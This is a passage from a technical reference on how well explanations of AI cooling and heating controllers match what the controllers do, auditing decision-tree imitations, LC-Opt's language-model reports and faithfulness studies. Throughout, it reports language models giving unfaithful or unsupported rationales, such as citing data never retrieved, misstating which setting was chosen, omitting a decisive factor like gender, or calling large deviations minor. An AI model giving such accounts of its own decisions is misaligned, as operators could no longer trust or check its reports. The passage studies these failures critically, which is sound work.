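The figures for the rules come from a separate test, but the learned policies scored almost the same in both tests, so a rough comparison seems fair. The tower tree kept about a quarter of the policy's advantage over the rules, and the cabinet trees kept none. The trees therefore leave out most of what makes the learned policy better than the rules, which is probably what an operator most wants explained.

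### Is a tree with 1,695 nodes readable?

Nobody will read the whole tree, but each decision follows a single path through it, with at most 17 tests in the tower tree. Many of these tests concern the same quantity, so a program can combine them. For example, it can shorten tests for a wet-bulb temperature below 18 °C, above 12 °C and below 15 °C to "between 12 and 15 °C". The cabinet policy has six inputs, so even a path of 28 tests in the valve tree reduces to at most six ranges, which an operator could read in a few seconds.

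The ranges still don't show which condition mattered. The tower controller chooses among a limited number of actions, so many of the 848 end points must lead to the same action, and crossing one of the limits may not change it. To identify the condition that mattered, a program would have to find the nearest end point with a different action and report the condition that separates the two.

A tree is more useful as a summary of the policy's general tendencies. In the tower tree, the wet-bulb temperature and the temperature of the water leaving the tower dominate the first five or six layers, while the power use of each cell matters mostly in the middle layers. This makes physical sense, because the gap between water temperature and wet-bulb temperature largely determines how hard a tower must work. An engineer could use this summary to check whether the policy uses sensible inputs, without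 relying on the tree for any particular decision.

To check a particular decision, a program can at least run the tree and the policy on the same observation and discard the tree's path if their actions differ. The two can still produce the same action for different reasons, so a more direct test is to change the original policy's inputs and see how its action changes.

### Distilled language models

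Naug and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on the policies' recorded actions using QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They present the result as a controller that can also explain its actions in plain language. In their comparison, the version based on a Qwen model had the lowest average blade temperature and the lowest tower power, outperforming the learned policy it imitated.

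This result is good for control, but it counts against using the model to explain the original policy. A copy that outperforms the original must act differently at least some of the time, and the team compared the models' results, not how often their actions agreed. The recorded data also contain only observations and actions, not the reasons for those actions. Fine-tuning on them can teach a language model what the policy does, but any explanation it writes still draws on its general knowledge of cooling. If the plant runs on the distilled model, differences from the old policy no longer matter, and the question is whether the model explains its own decisions accurately.

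### Language models in control

Two studies from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used language models to control a heater and a fan. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used GPT-4o to run a physical greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres. Some versions of the controller used only the prompt, while others could query records of earlier experiments or call a program that predicts temperatures. Each version gave a short rationale with its settings.

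The team published summaries of several decisions, and two of them give unsupported reasons. In one, the model had to use past data to raise the temperature from 28.4 to 31 °C. It looked up the date of the earlier experiment but never retrieved the measurements. It then set the heater to 0.75, switched on the fan and cited "historical data". In the other, the target was 30 °C, and the prediction program gave 28.93 °C for a heater setting of 0.8 and 30.08 °C for full power. The summary wrongly states that 0.8 came closest to the target, when its predicted temperature was 1.07 °C too low. The rationale also mentions a risk of overshooting, which might justify choosing 0.8, but the predicted overshoot at full power was only 0.08 °C.

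These errors are visible only because Rasheed and colleagues list the prompt, tool calls and retrieved data next to each rationale. A simple safeguard would be to block any action whose rationale cites evidence the model has not retrieved.

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) compared five models on a box of the same size, with a new decision every minute for about six hours. The best, Qwen-3 14B, kept the temperature within 0.086 °C of the target on average. The team also examined whether the stated reasons fitted the actions:

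- With the temperature exactly at the target, Phi-4 Mini wrote that no action was needed and switched on the fan.
- With the box 5 °C too warm, Phi-4 Mini turned the heater to full power, with the reason "increase heater to reduce temperature".
- Under an instruction to use the fan as little as possible, GPT-4o wrote that it could slightly reduce the heater from its previous setting of 0.40, and set it to 0.50.

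The second Phi-4 Mini example is the least worrying as an explanation, because the reason matches the action and reveals a mistake about physics that an operator would spot at once. In the other two, an operator who read only the text would misunderstand what the equipment was doing. Østensen and colleagues describe the larger models as always coherent in their experiments, but the GPT-4o example contradicts this. Current models are much stronger than any of the five and probably make such errors less often. A program can catch most of them by comparing the text with the command.

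A reason that fits the action is harder to assess. The prompt in this study has the model write its reasoning before the settings. Language models generate each word based on the words before it, so the reasoning could influence the settings, but the GPT-4o example shows that it doesn't always.

### A supervisor that chooses among controllers

*Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses a language model to supervise four controllers, each trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every five minutes, each controller proposes an action for a simulated heat pump. The language model receives the proposals, the reward expected from each in the next step, and forecasts of electricity prices and temperature setpoints. It then picks one proposal or blends two, and writes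 a short reason.

Over ten simulated days, GPT-4.1 earned 5.1% more reward by picking proposals than the best of the four controllers earned alone. The two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than that controller in both modes. Demirel and colleagues say they evaluate how informative the explanations are, but their results cover only rewards, invalid outputs, speed and cost.

Here the prompt asks for the choice before the reason. A model that follows this order has already chosen when it writes the reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice. The reason may still be accurate, but the model could also have picked the proposal with the highest expected reward and then given electricity prices as the reason.

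If the supervisor picks a proposal to heat at 60% power, its reason may explain why it preferred that proposal to the other three, but it doesn't explain why the chosen controller, a separate neural network, proposed 60%. If the supervisor blends proposals, the final action may be one that no controller proposed. For example, 70% of an action of 0.8 plus 30% of an action of 0.2 gives 0.62. When the language model produces invalid output twice in a row, one of the four controllers takes over, and there is no supervisor's reason to report. With badly chosen settings, this happened to Llama-3.1-8B in 9.31% of steps, or about 27 times a day.

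### Do language models know why they chose?

Outside plant control, researchers have measured whether such self-explanations match what drove the answer. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70% of trials, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

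Their method turns this kind of test into a score. A second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed. The actual effect of a fact is the average shift these edits cause in the distribution of answers. Its implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the facts in a question, so a score of 1 means that the more a fact affects the answers, the more often the explanations cite it.

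On 30 medical exam questions, with 50 answers to each version, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. Scores were higher on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, at 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude. In one medical question, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and nearly always cited the patient's vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

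All three models are now old, and the scores are very uncertain (0.05 to 0.65 for GPT-4o on the medical questions), so they and the ranking are a poor basis for choosing a model today. But the study shows that a fluent, relevant explanation can omit the main influence on a decision. Similarly, a controller could respond mainly to electricity prices while every report it produces is about blade temperatures.

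In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper without experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) share the doubts about self-explanations but also dispute the tests. They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produces its answers, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. They also object to tests that alter the input, arguing that the same prompt can produce different answers, that trivial edits such as a missing comma can change the result, that a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, and that artificial inputs may trigger unusual behaviour.

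These are good reasons to distrust a test based on one run, but they seem to matter less for more careful tests. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, which deals with much of the random variation. A tester can measure sensitivity to wording by making harmless edits and checking that a real change in the data has a larger effect. If a model cites the blade temperature but acts the same whatever the temperature is, the test has shown that the explanation is misleading, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept. Plant data also make testing easier, since a program can change a number without rewriting a story around it. Correlated inputs such as heat load and blade temperature are still a problem, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are correlated.

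Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, and they insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". An operator would therefore need to check a language-model controller's stated reason before relying on it, even though the reason comes from the software that made the decision.

### What a report should disclose

A report should name both the software that chose the action and the source of the explanation, because an operator can't tell from the text whether they are the same. The further details depend on the arrangement:

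| Source of the explanation | What the report should also state |
|---|---|
| A language model commenting on a separate policy | What evidence about the policy it received, if any |
| A tree or other imitation | The imitation's action at this step, next to the controller's; its average error |
| A language model that chose the action | The data and tool results it used; whether it wrote the reason before or after the action |
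| A language model supervising other controllers | Which controller proposed the action; any blending; whether the fallback was active |

Every report should include version numbers. An imitation describes the policy it was distilled from, so it can become out of date when that policy is retrained. Demirel and colleagues also warn that the performance of commercial language models can drift over time.

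The disclosure can be short. A hypothetical report on an LC-Opt cabinet might read: "The controller set the coolant to 29 °C. The tree used for explanations gives 33 °C for the same readings, so no reason is available." This is less satisfying than a paragraph about balancing heat loads, but it keeps the operator from acting on an explanation of a decision the controller didn't make.

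## What do published reports on a cooling controller get right and wrong?

Naug and colleagues presented LC-Opt in December 2025 and argued that plain-language explanations let operators "audit and validate control actions". Their paper prints fourteen such explanations, enough to try out the idea. The explanations copy numbers almost perfectly. Their errors are in interpreting those numbers, for example in judging whether a temperature is acceptable, naming the branch that gets the most coolant, or claiming that an action saves energy.

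How much a reader can check depends on the data printed beside each report:

| Reports | Data printed beside them | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two in the main text | All observed values and all action values | Almost every statement about the cabinet |
| Seven short ones in an appendix | Action values | Statements about actions; physical sense |
| Five longer ones in another appendix | None | Consistency within and between reports; physical sense |

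A 2024 Llama model and a 2025 Qwen model generated the five longer reports, and the paper doesn't name the model behind the other nine. Because the models are this old, their error rate is a poor guide to the rate a plant would see today. The kinds of error are still useful to know because an operator can check any report for them.

The audit below is this reference's own reading, and it sorts errors into four groups:

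- A setpoint error misstates a target temperature, how it changed, or what it does to the equipment.
- A deviation error misstates how far a measurement is from a goal or limit, or what the gap means.
- An action error misstates what the controller did with the valves, pumps or towers.
- An efficiency error claims a saving or a cost that the data don't support.

The two reports in the main text cover a warm cabinet and a cool one. The warm cabinet, whose raw values appeared earlier, had a coolant setpoint of 40.95 °C and a flow of 24.66 kg/s. The cool cabinet had a setpoint of 22.39 °C and a flow of 25.52 kg/s.

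| Cabinet and branch | Blade temperature | Heat load | Share of the cabinet's heat | Share of its coolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, branch 1 | 42.3 °C | 46.8 kW | 37% | 24% |
| Warm, branch 2 | 40.9 °C | 46.8 kW | 37% | 35% |
| Warm, branch 3 | 38.1 °C | 31.6 kW | 25% | 41% |
| Cool, branch 1 | 34.1 °C | 21.6 kW | 22% | 19% |
| Cool, branch 2 | 33.6 °C | 44.8 kW | 45% | 61% |
| Cool, branch 3 | 36.6 °C | 33.7 kW | 34% | 20% |

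### Setpoints

All nine shorter reports give the coolant setpoint correctly to two decimal places. They quote 24 action values in total, counting flows and valve shares, and 23 of these match the values printed beside them.

Some reports also describe how the setpoint changed, which is harder to justify. According to the warm cabinet's report, the controller "increases" the setpoint to 40.95 °C. Two appendix reports use "elevated" and "held". The cabinet policy outputs an absolute temperature, and its observation doesn't include the previous setpoint. A model given one observation and one action therefore can't determine whether the setpoint rose, fell or stayed the same. Adding the previous action to the prompt would solve this.

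The warm cabinet's report also omits the most important fact about its setpoint. In LC-Opt's model, heat passes from the blades to the coolant at the rate

Q = G × (T_blade − T_coolant)

where G depends on the coolant's properties and flow. With coolant at 40.95 °C, the temperature differences are:

- branch 1: 42.30 − 40.95 = +1.35 °C
- branch 2: 40.89 − 40.95 = −0.06 °C
- branch 3: 38.10 − 40.95 = −2.85 °C

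Coolant at 40.95 °C would cool the first group of blades slightly, do almost nothing for the second and heat the third. Because the blades keep producing heat, all three groups would end up hotter than the coolant, and so above LC-Opt's 40 °C limit.

The rule-based baseline never sets the coolant above 30 °C. The learned policy kept blades in range most of the time in tests, so a setpoint of 40.95 °C is either an unusual decision or a sign of bad data, such as a faulty unit conversion. An operator would want a warning in either case, but the report presents the setpoint as a routine energy saving. Hewlett Packard Enterprise repeats the example with the same figures in the project's documentation, which makes a misprint less likely.

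One appendix report gets the effect of a setpoint backwards. It describes high temperatures and heat loads in branches 2 and 3, and says the controller raised the coolant temperature to 29.42 °C "to handle heat stress", but warmer coolant removes less heat. If the blades were at 42 °C, for example, raising the coolant from 27.42 to 29.42 °C would reduce the temperature difference from 14.58 to 12.58 °C, so the coolant would remove about 14% less heat at the same flow.

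That 29.42 °C is the warmest of the seven setpoints in the appendix. The coldest, 27.09 °C, belongs to a cabinet whose temperatures "lean toward the lower end". The two cabinets in the main text show the same pattern, with warmer coolant where the blades are hotter. The policy may be responding to heat in a way that makes little sense, or the coolant may already have been warm long enough to heat the blades, in which case the high temperatures would be a result of the setpoint and not a reason for it. There are too few examples to tell which explanation is right, but none of the reports mentions the possibility that the coolant heated the blades.

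### Deviations

For the warm cabinet, branch 1 was 2.30 °C above the 40 °C limit and branch 2 was 0.89 °C above it. Only branch 3 was below the limit, by 1.90 °C. The cabinet's report nevertheless describes the temperatures as "within tolerable bounds", and the expert who reviewed it accepted that judgement.

One report calls 42.3 °C "tolerable", but an appendix report describes readings of 44.58, 41.27 and 42.7 °C as high, so an operator can't learn much from the adjectives. Naug and colleagues score the controller on a range of 20 to 40 °C, and the first report mentions no other range. They call that range ideal, so "tolerable" could still be right if a blade at 42 °C comes to no harm.

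The five longer reports offer a different test, because they appear to describe the same state of a plant with five cabinets. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Agentic Explainable Control* compares the two models on this scenario. Cabinet 5 was at 26.38 °C and had a goal of 39.99 °C, so its deviation was 26.38 − 39.99 = −13.61 °C. The reports treat it very differently:

| Report | Description of the deviation |
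|---|---|
| Qwen, short | "Minor deviations" |
| Qwen, detailed | Cabinet 5 "significantly below" its goal |
| Qwen, very detailed | −13.62 K |
| Llama, detailed | Deviations "especially in cabinets 1 and 5", without size or direction |
| Llama, very detailed | None; temperatures "relatively uniform" |

Qwen's very detailed report is correct, apart from a difference of 0.01 that rounding could explain. Llama's report gives cabinet 5's temperature correctly but leaves out the goal. It describes the system as slightly warmer than ideal because of low tower cooling, and cites the invented months of reliable operation as evidence of stability. A reader would conclude that the plant was running a little warm, when one cabinet was almost 14 °C below its goal.

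More detail improved Qwen's report but made Llama's worse, so asking for a longer report doesn't guarantee a better one. A busy operator would be most likely to read Qwen's short report, which describes a 13.6 °C gap as a minor deviation.

Even the correct figure is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain what the goal is. LC-Opt's reward favours low blade temperatures in general and includes no separate goal for each cabinet. The goals in the reports run from 20.7 °C for cabinet 1 to 39.99 °C for cabinet 5, and Qwen's very detailed report uses "goal" and "setpoint" interchangeably. The meaning of −13.62 depends on which kind of number 39.99 is:

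- If it is an upper limit, a cabinet at 26.38 °C is comfortably within it.
- If it is a coolant setpoint, the cabinet may simply not have warmed up yet.
- If it is a temperature that the cabinet should reach, the cabinet is too cold.

Qwen's report adopts the last reading and concludes that the controller is overcooling the cabinets. It then recommends running the cooling tower harder "to improve heat rejection capacity and reduce unnecessary overcooling". This would not reduce overcooling, because a tower that works harder sends colder water to the cabinets' heat exchangers. If the valves there stay as they are, the cabinets get even colder. If the valves close to hold the coolant at its setpoint, the cabinets stay at the same temperature and the tower uses more power for no benefit. The documentation page repeats the advice without comment.

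The diagnosis behind the advice has the same flaw. The report identifies very low tower cooling and overcooled cabinets as two problems, but low tower cooling can't cause overcooled cabinets. Llama's short-term advice, to monitor temperatures and adjust the valves as needed, is safer only because it is vague.

### Actions

The warm cabinet's report correctly notes that branch 3 receives the most coolant, but describes this as "targeting demand", even though branch 3 had the lowest heat load and temperature of the three. The controller allocated coolant in the reverse order of temperature, giving the hottest blades the least.

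Naug and colleagues state that each valve should ideally open in proportion to its branch's heat. For branches 1 to 3, that would give shares of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25, but the controller set them to 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41. Of the total flow of 24.66 kg/s, branch 1 received 5.9 kg/s for its 46.8 kW of heat and branch 3 received 10.1 kg/s for 31.6 kW, which is two and a half times as much coolant per kilowatt. If the coolant behaves like water, it would warm by about 1.9 °C in branch 1 and by only 0.7 °C in branch 3.

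"Targeting demand" is generally a reasonable description of the policy. Over a test run, Naug and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.68 between heat load and valve opening, where 1 would mean a higher load always went with a wider opening. (The ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was only 0.14.) So a language model that always wrote that the coolant follows the heat would often be right, but it would be wrong when the controller does something odd, which is what an operator most needs to hear about.

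Naug and colleagues acknowledge that the policy sometimes gives branch 1 too little coolant, leaving it slightly too warm, and they connect this with the branch's usually low heat load. This may be one of those cases, but here branch 1 had as high a load as any other branch and still got the smallest share of the coolant.

In the cool cabinet, the report correctly identifies branch 2 as relatively cool. It then says this allows the controller to redistribute cooling "toward more loaded or hotter branches", which implies that coolant is moving away from branch 2. But branch 2 had the highest heat load and received 61% of the coolant. Coolant might still have been moving away from it if its share was even larger a step earlier, but the report had no data from an earlier step. The report also cites the setpoint of 22.39 °C and the flow of 25.52 as evidence of redistribution. Both values apply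 to the whole cabinet, so they can't show how the coolant was divided.

The same report recommends cutting branch 1's share to 0.1 and giving the rest to branch 3, because branch 3 has a higher workload. The premise is correct: branch 3 had 33.7 kW and branch 1 had 21.6 kW. If "the rest" means the 0.09 taken from branch 1, the effect on the coolant's rise in temperature would be roughly as follows, again assuming that it behaves like water:

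| Split of coolant | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's: 0.19, 0.61, 0.20 | 1.1 °C | 0.7 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Recommended: 0.10, 0.61, 0.29 | 2.0 °C | 0.7 °C | 1.1 °C |
| Alternative: 0.19, 0.52, 0.29 | 1.1 °C | 0.8 °C | 1.1 °C |

The recommendation helps branch 3, which has the hottest blades, but leaves branch 1 worse off than branch 3 was before. Taking the 0.09 from branch 2 would help branch 3 just as much and leave the three branches more evenly cooled. The expert reviewer praised the recommendation. Comparing the options properly would require a simulation, since blade temperatures also depend on how the flow changes heat transfer.

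The appendix reports make smaller mistakes about the valves. The observations aren't printed, so the first column below relies on each report's own description of the heat loads:

| Branches with high heat load | Coolant shares, branches 1 to 3 | Report's description of the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | Nearly even |
| 2 and 3 | 0.27, 0.36, 0.37 | Slightly more to branch 2 |
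| 1 | 0.29, 0.36, 0.35 | Slight tilt toward branch 3 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 | Slightly more to branch 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.26, 0.38, 0.36 | Favours the high-demand branches |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | Slight emphasis on branch 2 |

Three of these reports single out a branch that didn't have the largest share, and a fourth overlooks a tie. The three branches fell short of the largest share by only 0.01, or about 0.3 kg/s, which hardly matters for the plant but does matter for the explanation. In the last row, the report describes branch 2 as the most stressed and presents its share as a response to that stress, but branch 1 received slightly more. In the fourth row, the report calls the split a "targeted strategy" for branch 2, though branch 1 got exactly as much.

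The report in the third row has a bigger problem. According to the report, power was notably high only in branch 1, but it omits that branch 1 received the least coolant (0.29) and comments instead on the 0.35 that went to branch 3. The first row has a milder version of this problem. Its phrase "nearly even" is accurate, but the branch with the lowest load got the most coolant. The fifth report is correct, and Naug and colleagues single out a seventh, which isn't in the table, for pointing out that a branch with little heat received less coolant.

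The third row's report also contains the only copied number that doesn't match. It gives the flow as 28.11 kg/s, but the printed action has 27.87. The setpoint and valve share both match, so the report does belong to that action. The first row's action also has a flow of 27.87, so someone may have copied that value into the third row by mistake when preparing the table, in which case the report was right. The difference is under 1%, and only the original log could show which number is correct.

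The longer reports get parts of the plant's layout wrong. Llama's very detailed report says the valves divide coolant among the five coolant distribution units, but they divide it among the three branches inside a cabinet. Qwen's very detailed report says each cabinet receives "approximately 33.33%" of the total power. That would add up to 167% across the five cabinets, and an equal share would be 20%. One third is the right figure for a blade group within a cabinet, and Qwen's detailed report gives it correctly for the coolant.

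Both models' reports also describe the tower as cooling at a very low level, which Qwen's reports identify as action 0. If action 0 is one of the tower controller's setpoint steps, it shows which way the setpoint moved, but not how hard the tower was working. A tower running at nearly full power could receive the same action. Both models use the label "very low cooling", so it probably came from the prompt, and it would mislead a careful human writer too.

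### Efficiency

The general idea behind the warm cabinet's report is sound. Warmer coolant can save energy because the towers don't have to cool the water as far. Whether saving energy could have been the policy's purpose depends on its training reward, and whether the action saved any at this step depends on figures the report doesn't include. The report also mentions environmental compliance and social benefits in "energy-constrained regions", but the temperatures, heat loads and action values provide no evidence for either.

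The cool cabinet's report makes the stronger claim that the decision "maximizes performance-per-watt". Supporting it would require figures for the computing work done and the power used, under this action and every alternative. The available numbers raise some doubt, because this cabinet produced 100.0 kW of heat, 20% less than the warm cabinet's 125.2 kW, but received 3% more coolant, which would warm by only about 0.9 °C. There may be a good reason for so much flow, but pumping more coolant normally takes more power, and the report doesn't account for the pump.

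The longer reports give an efficiency score of 0.6166 without defining it. Both models' reports contain the same figure, so it is unlikely to be made up, but it could mean very different things. If the score were 1 minus the tower's power as a fraction of its maximum, the tower would be running at 38% of its maximum power. If it were the plant's power divided by that of the rule-based baseline, the controller would be saving 38%, and a lower score would be better.

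Both models nevertheless call the score moderate, and Qwen's very detailed report finds "room for improvement". Even with a formula, a single score couldn't show whether improvement was possible. On a hot, humid day with heavy computing loads, 0.6166 might be the best any controller could achieve. Comparing it with the previous hour's score could at least show whether efficiency had risen or fallen, provided that the formula was the same and the weather and heat loads were similar. The comparison would not show that the controller had caused the change.

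The score also does not ensure that the explanations are consistent. Qwen's detailed report says that low tower cooling saves energy directly, but its very detailed report says that the same setting uses more energy for the same cooling effect. Llama's detailed report says that the valve positions use more energy than "other configurations", without giving figures for any, but its very detailed report says that they minimise energy use. Each pair of reports comes from the same model and apparently concerns the same state.

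Qwen's detailed report is probably closer to the truth about the tower, since less cooling usually means less fan power. But the pumps might have to move more of the warmer water to compensate. LC-Opt's simulator could calculate the net effect by running the plant forward with the chosen action and again with an alternative. A report could then support an efficiency claim with figures, as in this hypothetical example: "Over the next hour, the simulation predicts 12 kWh less tower energy and 3 kWh more pump energy than with the previous setpoint."

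## How accurate are these explanations when measured, and why do they fail?

Accuracy depends heavily on the model and on what the prompt contains. In simple simulated tasks, the best models of 2024 and 2025 made almost no mistakes when researchers told them which inputs had influenced the controller and what each action did. Weaker models got many of the same cases wrong, and models given only a log did badly on complicated systems. Most of the measurements come from games and textbook control problems, so they are better evidence of how errors arise than of how often they would occur in a plant.

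### Explaining an action with attributions in the prompt

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on two simulated tasks. In Cartpole, a learned controller observes four values and pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. In Lunar Lander, the controller observes eight values and fires a spacecraft's left, right or main engine, or none, to land on a pad.

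For each action, the prompt contained the observation, the action and an attribution for every input. The team calculated the attributions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the output responds to each input as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. The prompt also explained what each action does and listed common mistakes to avoid. The models that wrote LC-Opt's longer reports received far less information.

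The team graded each explanation by hand on two scales from 0 to 2:

- Soundness is about physics and purpose. An explanation scores 2 if it correctly describes what the action does and how this serves the goal, 1 if it is vague or incomplete, and 0 if it contains a factual error or contradicts the goal.
- Fidelity is about the inputs. An explanation scores 2 if it names all the inputs with the largest attributions, 1 if it names some of them, and 0 if it names none, cites irrelevant ones or is unsound.

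Suppose tilt and rotation had the largest attributions when the controller fired the left engine. The explanation "to reduce left tilt and leftward rotation" would score 2 for fidelity, "to reduce left tilt" would score 1, and an explanation based on vertical speed would score 0.

The table gives average soundness over three runs on 15 situations per task. The last two columns show the effect of two methods for improving the explanations.

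| Model | Cartpole | Lander | Lander, with search | Lander, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.75 | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Fidelity scores on the lander were the same as the soundness scores or up to 0.15 lower. The two are close partly because an unsound explanation automatically gets zero for fidelity.

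The harder task exposed large differences between models. From Cartpole to the lander, the share of unsound explanations rose by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 48 for Llama 70B. It did not change for o1-preview or DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer. The typical error was to reverse the effect of an engine, for example by writing that the left engine counters a tilt to the right. The models made this error even though the prompt stated the correct effect and warned against the mistake. (The LC-Opt report that presents warmer coolant as a remedy for heat stress has the same kind of error.)

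In the search method, the model writes an explanation, criticises it, rewrites it and grades the result. A program chooses which version to refine next. After four rounds, it returns the version with the highest quality score:

Q = (average grade + lowest grade)/2

Grades of 6 and 2 give Q = 3, while two grades of 4 give Q = 4, so the search favours versions that do well every time. On average, the search raised soundness by 23% and fidelity by 17% for the larger models. Fine-tuning on 500 explanations per task, written by o1-preview and checked by the team, raised soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52% for the smaller models. These percentages appear to be shares of the two-point scale, not relative increases, since fine-tuning almost quadrupled Llama 8B's soundness score on the lander. Adding the search to the fine-tuned Llama 8B lowered its score from 1.90 to 1.48.

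The search's success depended mostly on which model graded the drafts. When DeepSeek R1 graded Llama 70B's drafts, soundness on the lander rose from 1.22 to 1.90, but when R1 only criticised them, it rose to 1.27. With R1 both grading and criticising, Llama 8B's soundness rose from 1.00 to 2.00. A weak model can apparently write a correct explanation without being able to recognise it, so a plant might gain more from a better checker than from a better writer. However, the search needs 16 model calls for each explanation, which would take over a minute at the speed of LC-Opt's detailed reports.

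If the 15 situations were a random sample, a model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of up to about 18% (95% confidence limit). A plant needs a very low rate. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, so even a 1% error rate would produce about three wrong explanations daily.

The scales would need changes before a plant could use them. Fidelity measures whether the text repeats the attributions, so it can't reveal a fault in the attributions, such as the one Kim and colleagues found in their SHAP code. Soundness has a more serious flaw, because an explanation that contradicts the goal scores 0. If a badly trained controller steered away from the landing pad, an accurate explanation would fail, while one that falsely described a careful approach might pass.

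### Predicting a controller from its log

*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could predict a controller's next action, or whether each measurement would rise, fall or stay the same after a given action. The prompts contained a description of the task and a log of recent observations, actions and rewards, but no attributions. Predicting a controller's behaviour is different from explaining it, but a model that understands the controller should be able to do so, and the predictions can be checked exactly against the recorded data.

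The data came from seven tasks and provided about 2,000 questions. For three of the tasks, the table shows the best average result among GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3:

| Task | Next action | Next action, by chance | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | 87% | 33% | 41% |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link arm | 65% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Pendulum: swing up a pendulum and balance it | 17% | 10% | 9.5% |

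The 87% for Mountain Car is less impressive than it looks. The car has to accelerate in one direction for many steps, so a program that always repeated the last action might also score well.

The models were much worse at predicting what an action would do. A prediction seems to have counted as correct only if it was right about every measurement, and Acrobot has six measurements and the pendulum three. All three models did worse than random guessing. Since the measurements rarely stay exactly the same, guessing "rise" or "fall" for each measurement would be right about 1.6% of the time for Acrobot and 12.5% for the pendulum. A claim that an action will save energy or cool a blade is the same kind of prediction, which is another reason to get it from a simulator.

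Three robot-arm tasks were the closest in form to a cooling plant. They had 25 measurements and four continuous outputs, compared with five outputs for LC-Opt's cabinet controller. The models did poorly at predicting the arm's actions and scored zero on predicting its full state.

The form of the data also affected accuracy. When the models had to say which of ten ranges the pendulum's next torque would fall into, GPT-3.5's best accuracy was 39%. Its best rose to 57% when it gave the torque as a number and a program found the range. Numbering the steps in the log generally improved accuracy, and removing the task description lowered it. More history helped at first, but beyond a few steps it often made no difference or lowered accuracy.

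### Reading the log or recalling the textbook?

Near the end of Mountain Car, the controller keeps accelerating to the right until the car reaches the goal. However much history the prompt contained, GPT-3.5 kept predicting that the controller would accelerate to the left to avoid overshooting, which carries no penalty in this task. Lu and colleagues attribute the error to a bias toward caution from the model's training. They also suspect that models treat a controller's actions as optimal. Their prompt may have encouraged this by describing the controller as "optimally trained". A similar phrase in a plant's prompt would encourage the model to justify every action.

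*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, tested the influence of textbook knowledge more directly. The researchers collected 44 failures from Lunar Lander and 47 from Frozen Lake, in which a controller must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a prompt that included the task's full documentation, for a total of 546 explanations.

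The team then disguised Lunar Lander by removing every mention of its name and reversing the order of the eight values in each observation, but left the events unchanged. The three models wrote another 132 explanations from these prompts. GPT-5 graded every explanation for correctness, by comparing it with one written by a person, and for five other qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. One researcher reviewed the grades and found them mostly reliable.

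With the name hidden, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-5 and Llama explanations scored as well as before or better on the other measures, so a reader would have had no warning that they had become less accurate.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with GPT-5 and Llama relying on memorized knowledge of a famous test problem while DeepSeek relied more on the data. They show the changes only in plots, describe them as modest, and acknowledge that the disguise may not have fully worked. Another possible cause of the drop is that hiding the name removed legitimate information about what the controller should achieve. An engineer would also struggle with a log from an unnamed machine.

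A better test would keep the environment's name but change its physics, for example by swapping the effects of the left and right engines. A model that relies on memory would still give the usual explanation, but if it used the log, its explanation could reflect the swap. For a cooling plant, testers could give the simulator an unusual valve layout and check whether the reports describe it correctly.

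Average scores were lower on every measure with the long prompt, which contained the full documentation, though correctness fell only slightly. GPT-5 and DeepSeek scored higher on correctness with the short prompt, while Llama scored higher with the long one. Together with Lu and colleagues' result on task descriptions, this suggests giving a model the few facts relevant to the action rather than the whole manual.

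### Better standards for grading

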